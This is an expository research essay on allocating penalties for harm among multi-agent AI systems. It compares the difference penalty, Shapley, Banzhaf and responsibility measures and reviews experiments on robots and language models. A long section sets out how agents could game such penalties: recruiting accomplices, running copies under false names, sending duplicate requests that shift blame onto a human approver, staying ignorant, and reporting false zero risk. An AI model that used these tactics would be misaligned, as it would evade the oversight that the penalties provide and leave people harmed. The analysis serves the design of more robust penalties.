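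The steps can also be too small to notice. In the earlier case of 700 agents whose attack needed only 350, each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1/351. When one of them stops, the degree of each of the others rises to 1/350, a change of less than 0.00001. Multiplying the degree by the size of the harm makes the steps larger but doesn't add any in between. The difference penalty and the Shapley value change in proportion to the harm when the harm can be partial, but they also move in steps when the harm is all-or-nothing, such as a crash.

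Beckers's degree of responsibility, from *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, avoids part of the problem because it is based on probabilities. Only acts that make the outcome as unlikely as possible score 0, so an agent that minimises the score also minimises the probability of the outcome, as far as it can judge. The score changes smoothly with the probability, but it concerns a single event and ignores how much damage that event does.

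### Why not simply charge every agent for the whole harm?

An agent given the difference penalty learns to prefer the same actions as an agent penalised for the entire harm, because the two penalties differ by an amount that the agent cannot influence. Subtracting this amount removes noise from the penalty. Suppose an agent adds 2 hours of harm when it behaves badly, and the other agents add between 0 and 100 hours, varying from run to run. If the agent is penalised for the whole harm, its penalty may be 90 in a run where it behaved well and 12 in a run where it behaved badly, so it needs many runs to learn which action is better. Its difference penalty is always 2 when it behaves badly and 0 when it behaves well.

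*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* proves this for policy-gradient methods, the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use on language models. These methods make an agent's recent actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. Subtracting a quantity that doesn't depend on those actions from the reward leaves the average update unchanged, because the changes to individual updates cancel out across all the actions the agent might have taken. The team's reward without the agent is such a quantity if the system calculates it independently of what the agent did in that run.

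The theorem doesn't guarantee that the updates become less noisy. They do so only if the team's reward without the agent is closer than 0 is to an ideal value, which is an average of the team's reward that gives more weight to runs with larger updates. The condition may fail if the other agents do badly without the missing one for reasons unrelated to its contribution. For example, *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes agents that each examine one region of a scan and another agent that combines their findings into a report. Removing one region's findings gives the combining agent an input unlike any it has trained on, so the resulting difference in reward partly reflects how well that agent handles missing findings.

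### Dividing a side-effect penalty among robots

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) reports the most direct experiment on penalties for harm. Its robots do no damage individually but cause problems together, as when several warehouse robots block a narrow corridor with large shelves. Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task. A central program then calculates the joint penalty for side effects, divides it among the robots and has them plan again. The task always takes priority, so there is no weight λ, and a robot changes its plan only if the new one performs its task equally well. Some side effects are unavoidable.

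The RECON method first calculates how much lower the joint penalty could have been if a given robot had made a different choice, such as carrying a smaller shelf. It adds the highest possible joint penalty to this number and halves the sum. Each robot then receives a share of the joint penalty in proportion to its result.

The robots' shares add up to the whole penalty, so RECON has the efficiency property that the difference penalty lacks. But adding the highest possible penalty pulls the shares closer together. Suppose the joint penalty is at its highest possible value of 10, one robot could have brought it down to 0, and the other could not have changed it. Their results are 10 and 5, so their shares are about 6.7 and 3.3. The second robot bears a third of a penalty it had no power over, whereas the Shapley value and the difference penalty would give it a share of zero.

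The penalty in these experiments grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, because an eleventh robot in a blocked corridor makes little difference. This makes the penalty nearly overdetermined. If it equals ln(N + 1) for N robots, ten robots cause a penalty of 2.40, and removing any one of them lowers it by only 0.095. The ten difference penalties add up to about 40% of the total penalty. With 100 robots, the difference penalties would add up to about 22%.

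Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated underwater robots that collect samples near coral, cooks in a shared kitchen and warehouse robots, with five versions of each. RECON produced lower side-effect penalties than a difference reward and than a method in which each robot gives some weight to the others' penalties. In these comparisons, the half of the robots with the most blame could change their plans. With 100 robots, RECON took 4 minutes for the underwater task, 12 for the warehouse and 205 for the kitchen, compared with 3, 10 and 174 for the difference reward.

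They also tested two real wheeled robots on a delivery task with a map on which some side effects were unavoidable.

| Method | Share of states with side effects |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 40.33% |
| Difference reward | 38.86% |
| Weight on the other robot's penalty | 46.83% |
| RECON with a learned penalty model | 10.33% |

The large gap between the last row and the others doesn't show that dividing the whole penalty is better than charging the difference. The version of RECON in the robot test also used a machine-learning model to predict the blame in situations that the first plans had not reached, and its training data included imagined alternatives. The difference reward seems to have had no such model, so it gave the robots no information about new routes. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also compared the actual penalty with the highest penalty that the robot's other choices would have caused,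 not with the penalty if the robot had refrained. They left out the Shapley value because it takes too long to calculate for hundreds of robots. A fair test would give every rule the same prediction model and let the robots learn over many rounds instead of planning twice.

### Credit among language-model agents

Most recent experiments divide credit for a success rather than blame for a harm. The arithmetic is the same with the sign reversed, so these experiments provide some evidence about which scores can be used to train language models.

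*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* trains pairs of models on mathematics problems. The Thinker writes out its reasoning and the Solver gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the reward for the joint answer minus the reward when the Solver answers alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets 0 for a correct joint answer, while a shared reward would have encouraged it as if it had helped. The method can't calculate the Solver's credit in the same way, because without a Solver there is no answer.

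In the main experiment the researchers trained four base models, once with a shared reward and once with the counterfactual credit.

| Base model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, counterfactual credit | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
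| Qwen3, 4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

Across all five test sets, counterfactual credit did better in 13 of 18 comparisons and worse in five. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the improvements amount to 5 to 11 more correct answers. On AMC23, one problem seems to equal 2.5 percentage points, so the larger differences there come from about four to six problems. The researchers trained each model only once per method and warn against reading much into small differences. With a different training algorithm, the 7B model OLMo 3 scored 84.4% on MATH500 with counterfactual credit and 87.0% with the shared reward. The comparison also doesn't account for the computing used by the extra runs without the Thinker.

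*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for a planner that breaks a question into subtasks and sends them to workers with search tools. SHARP credits each worker with the accuracy of the run minus the accuracy of the same run with that worker masked out. This is a difference reward, although the paper describes the credit as based on the Shapley value. The planner receives a fraction of the average of its workers' positive credits.

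SHARP answered 50.76% of the questions in MuSiQue, a test that requires combining several facts, while a similar system with only a shared reward answered 47.00%. Giving the new credit only to the planner raised the score to 47.60%, and giving it only to the workers raised it to 48.00%. On FRAMES, another test, SHARP beat the shared-reward system by only 0.19 points. SHARP also rewards agents for making valid tool calls, so the credit rule may not account for the whole gain.

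After training, 12.96% of the workers' calls had positive credit and 4.40% had negative credit. The remaining calls, about 83%, made no difference to whether the answer was right. Some of them were probably useless, but for others the result may have been overdetermined, for instance when two workers found the same fact. A difference reward gives 0 in both cases. It also gives the planner nothing for sending a second worker to check the first, although a check may be valuable in other runs.

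Neither paper compares its difference reward with the full Shapley average, so nobody has tested whether the reversal in the example of the two methods occurs in these systems. One reason is the amount of computation. With five workers, a full Shapley calculation for a single run needs results for up to 32 groups, while the difference reward needs five extra results. In 2025, *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* called training language models with Shapley shares an open challenge. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses the shares without training. Its agents, which have their own interests, talk, bargain and estimate each other's contributions to redistribute rewards. In its two-agent escape room example, both agents get equal shares.

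Difference rewards for single messages are rare too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reviewed methods for training groups of language models and found only one, called C3, that estimates how the result would have changed without a particular message. The computation C3 needs grows with the length of the run and the number of messages, so it would need a lot for an agent that causes harm after hundreds of steps.

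### Training on causation

No published experiment seems to have trained an agent with the degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), as its penalty. The closest is *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022), which penalises an agent only for harms it actually caused.

Herlau's agent chooses where to camp in a dry forest. A safe site earns a reward of 10. An unsafe site is easier to reach and earns 20, but a campfire there burns down the forest, which brings a penalty of 100. An arsonist will burn down the forest wherever the agent camps. The total reward is therefore −90 at the safe site and −80 at the unsafe one, so an agent that maximises total reward learns to camp at the unsafe site. Herlau regards this as clearly undesirable.

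His method applies the original Halpern-Pearl definition to find the actual causes of the fire. The unsafe campfire counts as one because it would have caused the fire if the arsonist had done nothing. The method then multiplies the cost of the fire by a blame score, which measures how much sooner the fire happened because of the agent's action. The score uses time because an unsafe campfire ends the simulation before the arsonist arrives. If it considered only whether events happened, the agent would seem to control whether the arsonist starts a fire. With this penalty, the agent learned not to cause the fire.

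Any blame score above 0.1 for the unsafe site would have been enough, since 20 − 100 × 0.1 = 10. The degree of responsibility would also have worked here, because it is 1/2 for the unsafe campfire, which gives 20 − 50 = −30. The difference penalty would not have worked, because the forest burns whatever the agent does.

But the forest burns down in both cases, so the agent at the safe site gives up a reward of 10 and at most delays the fire. Herlau's example shows that an agent can learn to avoid causing harm without reducing the harm. This distinction matters less if the arsonist doesn't always come. If he comes in a fraction q of the runs, the unsafe campfire adds 100 × (1 − q) to the average harm, so an agent trained on the difference penalty also learns to camp safely unless q is above 0.9.

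Other researchers calculate how an agent should act to keep its responsibility low, without training an agent. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, consider agents that pursue several values. They show that an agent reliably minimises its expected degree of responsibility if it chooses a strategy that minimises regret, as long as no other strategy is at least as good in every respect and better in some. Regret is the gap between what the agent achieved and the best it could have achieved. Mu and Najib calculate Nash equilibria for agents that weigh their reward against their Shapley share of an outcome's probability. These results apply when the agents know the whole game, whereas a learning agent has to discover from its penalties which actions are harmful.

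## Can an agent lower its score without lowering the harm?

Every score depends on what would have happened otherwise, so an agent can lower its score by doing less harm or by making sure the harm would have happened anyway. An agent can learn to do the latter without intending to cheat, because training reinforces whatever lowers the penalty, including behaviour the agent comes across by accident.

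### A second attempt in reserve

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare two versions of an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water before dinner. In both, he poisons it at the first chance and the victim dies. If he would have poisoned the water only then, his degree of responsibility is 1. If he would have tried again on finding the water clean, it is 1/2, because the death depends on his first act only if we also suppose that he passes up the second chance. By the same calculation, an assassin who would have used nine further chances if needed scores 1/10 for the same death.

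The other measures depend on how much of his behaviour the default action replaces.

| Score | One attempt planned | Would have tried again |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 |
| Difference penalty, Shapley and Banzhaf values, if the default replaces only the first act | 1 | 0 |
| The same three, if the default replaces everything he does that evening | 1 | 1 |

An AI agent that automatically retries a failed command is in the assassin's position. If the agent's penalty is calculated by rerunning one step without its act, the penalty falls to 0 when the agent's retry does the same damage.

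Triantafyllou and colleagues remove the loophole with a family of weighted scores:

degree = Σ b_c × (m_c/k_c) / Σ b_c.

The sum runs over every combination c of a cause, a contingency and an alternative action. m_c and k_c count actions as in the m/k score, except that k_c leaves out the agent's own actions in the contingency. The evaluator chooses the weights b_c, which may differ between agents. The assassin who would have tried again has one action in the cause and one in the contingency, so he scores 1/(2 − 1) = 1. An agent can no longer lower its score by planning more wrong moves for situations that never arise.

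The scores depend heavily on the choice of weights. In the five-card Goofspiel game that ended 0–0, the m/k score was 1 for one agent and 1/2 for its partner. Weighting all 19 combinations equally gives about 0.32 and 0.61, which reverses the ranking. The partner appears in more of the combinations, and most of its contingencies consist of its own later plays. Equal weights also halve the agent's score on the 60 GB disk, from 1 to 1/2, because they average over the cause that contains its act and the cause that contains the person's. An evaluator can avoid this by putting all of an agent's weight on the combination that gives it the highest ratio.

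### Finding accomplices

The weighted scores exclude only the agent's own backup actions. If a second assassin would have poisoned the water if he had found it clean, the contingency is his action, and the first assassin's score is 1/2 again.

The same thing happens if the others really act. Suppose the agent causes a harm, and several other actors each do something that would have been enough to cause it by itself.

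| Other actors | Difference penalty | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 0 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/512 |
| m | 0 | 1/(m+1) | 1/(m+1) | 1/2^m |

An agent that can recruit others can therefore gain from a harmful act. In the 40 GB disk example, writing 50 GB of logs earns the agent a reward of 5 and crashes the disk. The crash takes 12 hours of staff time however many agents write, and each hour attributed to the agent subtracts 1 from its reward. If the agent writes alone, it ends up with −7 under every measure. If one accomplice also writes 50 GB, the difference penalty drops to 0 and the agent keeps all 5. Under the other measures it needs two accomplices to gain, and it then ends up with 1 under the Shapley value or the degree of responsibility and 2 under the Banzhaf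 value.

If the accomplices are also learning, the Shapley penalties still add up to the whole harm, so the group gains nothing. Ten Banzhaf penalties add up to only about 2% of the harm.

### Splitting into copies

An agent may not need accomplices if it can run copies of itself under separate names. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues study this kind of trick among voters in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014). They consider it almost impossible to detect in open, anonymous settings such as the internet.

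Suppose the agent runs s copies beside one person on the 40 GB disk, and each of them writes 50 GB.

| Copies | Each copy's difference penalty | Each copy's degree of responsibility | Copies' combined Shapley value | Copies' combined Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/11 | 10/11 | about 0.01 |
| s | 0 | 1/(s+1) | s/(s+1) | s/2^s |

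Under the Shapley value, whether an agent can lower its penalty by copying itself depends on who receives the penalty. With s copies and one person, each copy's share is 1/(s+1), so the penalty falls for a copy that learns only from its own share. If one learner receives the sum of the copies' shares, its penalty rises and the person's share shrinks.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that this pattern is general when each additional actor adds less than the one before and a second copy adds nothing. As an actor adds copies, its combined Shapley value rises towards the harm it would cause alone. Its Banzhaf total stays the same after the first extra copy and then falls towards 0. The difference made by removing any one copy is 0 from the first extra copy on. In the paper's simulated game, where service sites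 compete for customers and one site copies itself up to 50 times, the Shapley and Banzhaf totals moved as predicted.

Han and colleagues studied payments for data, where a cheat could copy its data to earn more. They call the Banzhaf value and the difference "replication robust" because copying never raises the total payment. For a penalty this property is a weakness, because copying never raises the total penalty either. The copies need not be identical. If an actor varies them slightly to avoid detection, their combined score exceeds that of exact copies by at most the number of copies times the most that one varied copy can add to the others.

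The Shapley value no longer protects against this when the harm also requires another actor's action. Suppose a company loses money on a mistaken payment that goes out only if the agent requests it and a manager approves it. The agent sends the request from s accounts, the manager approves every request, and the company pays once.

| Accounts | Accounts' combined Shapley value | Manager's Shapley value | Each account's degree of responsibility | Manager's degree of responsibility |
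|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 10/11 | 1/10 | 1 |

With two or more accounts, the difference penalty for each falls from 1 to 0, and their combined Banzhaf value is s/2^s, as before. The agent can therefore reduce its blame under all four measures by sending duplicate requests, and the Shapley value shifts that blame to the human who was supposed to check them.

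An agent can also divide its work among its copies instead of duplicating it. Aziz and colleagues analyse weighted voting games, in which each player has a weight and a group succeeds if its total weight reaches a quota. A server that fails once it receives a certain number of gigabytes has the same structure. Suppose three agents each send 20 GB, and the third then splits into two agents that send 10 GB each.

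| Third agent's score | Server fails at 50 GB: whole | Server fails at 50 GB: split | Server fails at 60 GB: whole | Server fails at 60 GB: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference penalty, each part | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility, each part | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, combined | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value, combined | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

At 50 GB the harm requires only one of the two small parts, so the split halves the Shapley value. At 60 GB everything is necessary, so the split adds one more necessary actor. The Banzhaf value doesn't change because any two actors have the same combined value whether they are merged or separate. Aziz and colleagues use a Banzhaf index rescaled so that its scores add up to 1, and that index does change.

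When a player in a weighted voting game splits in two, its combined Shapley value provably stays below double the original, but it can fall to 2/(n+1) of the original, where n is the number of players before the split. With ten players whose shares are 1/10 each, one split can bring a player's share down to 1/55. When several large players split at once, *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) proves that their joint Shapley value stays below double their share of the total weight, while no such limit exists for the Banzhaf index. For a penalty, the limit on how far a share can fall matters more, but the paper only conjectures one.

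Aziz and colleagues show that working out in advance whether a split will raise a player's share is NP-hard. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (Rey and Rothe, 2013) places this problem and the matching one for mergers in a class that is probably harder still. These results give little protection against a learning agent. They concern worst cases, and Aziz and colleagues have a fast method for games with small whole-number weights. The hardness results also concern players who want a larger share, whereas a penalised agent wants a smaller one. And an agent in training doesn't have to predict the effect of a split, because it can try one and see what happens to its penalty.

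### Staying ignorant

The degree of blame uses the agent's own probabilities, so an agent that gives the harm a probability of 0 gets a degree of blame of 0, whatever it does.

Suppose a person copies video to the 60 GB disk in 30% of runs, and the agent can check without penalty whether this is happening. If it checks and writes its logs only when no one else is using the disk, it earns 5 in 70% of runs, or 3.5 on average, and nothing crashes. If it writes without checking, the staff lose an average of 3.6 hours.

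| Penalty | Average charge for writing without checking | Reward minus charge |
|---|---|---|
| Difference penalty | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Degree of responsibility × 12 hours | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Shapley or Banzhaf value | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Degree of blame × 12 hours, if the agent believes the risk is 30% | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Degree of blame × 12 hours, if the agent believes the risk is 0 | 0 | 5 |

Only the last row beats the 3.5 from checking, so ignorance lowers the degree of blame only if the agent underestimates the danger. An agent with accurate probabilities never raises its average blame by making a free check, since it could ignore the result and keep the same average. But if the evaluator takes those probabilities from the agent's own reports, training teaches the agent to report 0.

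Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness can reward an agent for staying ignorant, even when its beliefs are accurate. Suppose a server is equally likely to be healthy or stuck. The staff lose 12 hours if the agent restarts a healthy server or leaves a stuck one alone, and the agent earns a reward of 5 for each restart. If the agent doesn't look at the server, the chance of a loss is 50% whether or not it restarts. Restarting therefore doesn't raise the probability of a loss, and the agent's blameworthiness is 0. It collects 5 every time, while the staff lose 6 hours on average. If it looked, it could restart only stuck servers, earning 2.5 on average with no loss to the staff. Without the cost discount, the agent therefore does better by not looking. The degree of blame gives the right incentive here, because it penalizes a blind restart by 6.

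### Penalised for helping

An agent's scores can also rise when it makes a harm easier to prevent. Suppose eleven agents take part in a harm that needs six of them, and one agent persuades five of the others to stop but carries on itself. Six are still acting, so the harm is the same, but the agent has moved from the position of a voter in the 11–0 election to that of a winning voter in the 6–5 one. Its difference penalty rises from 0 to 1, its degree of responsibility from 1/6 to 1 and its Shapley value from 1/11 to 1/6. Only its Banzhaf value falls, from about 0.246 to about 0.031.

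The higher scores make some sense, because the agent could now prevent the whole harm by stopping. In training, though, they discourage the first step towards prevention. Suppose the harm is 12 hours, taking part earns the agent 5, and persuading the others doesn't reduce its reward. If it persuaded five others to stop and then stopped too, it would give up 5 to prevent a harm of 12. None of the four measures leads it to do this, because its penalised reward would be 0. If it leaves the others alone and takes part, it gets 5 under the difference penalty, 3 under the degree of responsibility and about 3.9 under the Shapley value. Under the Banzhaf value, it does best by persuading five others to stop and still taking part, which leaves it with about 4.6.

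### Repair: counting copies as one actor

If an evaluator treats the agent and its copies as a single actor, the scores in the payment example return to 1/2 each for the agent and the manager, however many accounts the agent uses. In the 40 GB disk example, the combined Shapley value also returns to 1/2, but the difference penalty stays at 0.

To group copies as one agent, the evaluator must know which actors are copies, and Han and colleagues point out that usually only the cheat knows how many identities it has. Separate agents can also abuse grouping by passing as one. In the 60 GB version of the server example, two agents that send 10 GB each have a combined Shapley value of 1/2 if they are counted separately and 1/3 if they are counted as one. If ten copies of a model work for ten unrelated customers, grouping them would penalize all ten for one copy's mistake, which teaches the other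 nine nothing useful.

How one actor is grouped also affects everyone else's share. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) found this effect in the pricing of training data in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. A seller can raise its total by dividing its data among shell companies. To prevent this, they calculate a Shapley value for each item of data and add up the values of a seller's items. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies their versions of Shapley's axioms and keeps a group's value independent of how the rest of the data is grouped.

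For the shared disk, the items could be gigabytes. The agent writes 50 GB and two people write 20 GB each to a disk with 60 GB free. All 90 gigabytes are interchangeable, so the 12 hours divide in proportion to volume. The agent gets about 6.7 hours and each person about 2.7, instead of 8 and 2, and splitting changes no one's total. But an actor that adds nothing to any group can now receive blame. If one actor writes 70 GB and another writes 5 GB, the second makes no difference to whether the disk overflows, yet it gets 0.8 hours. The remedy also fails if an agent can create new items at will. In the payment example the items are requests, and a second request still lowers the agent's total from 1/2 to 1/3.

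### Repair: counting the reactions an agent provokes

The accomplices in the disk example wrote their files only because the agent recruited them. If the evaluator lets their actions depend on what the agent does, nobody writes a file without the agent, and all four measures assign the whole harm to the agent. For the agent that persuades five others, the same change helps two of the measures.

| Score, with reactions | Persuades nobody, takes part | Persuades five, takes part | Persuades five, stops | What the agent learns |
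|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference penalty | 0 | 0 | −1 | To prevent the harm |
| Degree of responsibility (m/k) | 1 | 1 | 0 | To prevent the harm |
| Shapley value | 0.09 | −0.29 | −0.45 | To persuade five and take part |
| Banzhaf value | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.38 | To persuade five and take part |

The difference penalty now equals the agent's whole effect on the harm, so it gives the agent credit only when the harm disappears. The degree of responsibility is 1 in the first column because two of the agent's choices, taking part and not persuading anyone, together decided the outcome. The Shapley and Banzhaf values also give credit for imagined groups in which fewer agents take part and the persuasion would have been enough to prevent the harm. This gives the agent another way to lower its score without lowering the harm. With a reward of 5 for taking part, an agent that persuades five others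 to stop ends up with about 8.5 under the Shapley value if it carries on, against 5.5 if it also stops.

This repair needs a model of what everyone else would have done, which is much harder to build than a model of a disk. It also doesn't penalize the recruits, whose difference penalties and Shapley values are 0, so if they are learning too, nothing teaches them to refuse. Under the degree of responsibility, an agent that takes no part but could have talked five others out of it scores 1 for its silence. More worryingly, the difference penalty gives a reward of 12 for stopping the others by any means, so lying to them or locking their accounts is rewarded as much as a good argument.

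### Repair: using the designer's beliefs

An evaluator can calculate the degree of blame from the designer's probabilities instead of the agent's. If the designer puts the risk on the 60 GB disk at 30%, the agent scores 3.6 for writing, even if it believes the risk is 0.

But a fixed 30% also applies to an agent that has checked and found the disk unused. Such an agent earns 0.7 × (5 − 3.6) = 0.98 on average, less than the 1.4 it gets by writing blindly, so it learns not to check. The designer has to base blame on what the agent would have known after a reasonable check, as Chockler and Halpern do for the doctor who should have measured her patient's blood pressure. The charge is then 12 when the person is copying and 0 when the disk is free, so the agent earns more by checking than by writing blindly. When a check would reveal everything, as here, this degree of blame equals the degree of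 responsibility.

The designer has to decide which checks are reasonable for every kind of task, and also has to foresee the dangers, because a danger that the designer gives a probability of 0 adds nothing to the agent's score, even if the agent knows about it. Using the higher of the agent's and the designer's probabilities would fix this, but it would also penalise the agent for reporting a danger that the designer had missed.
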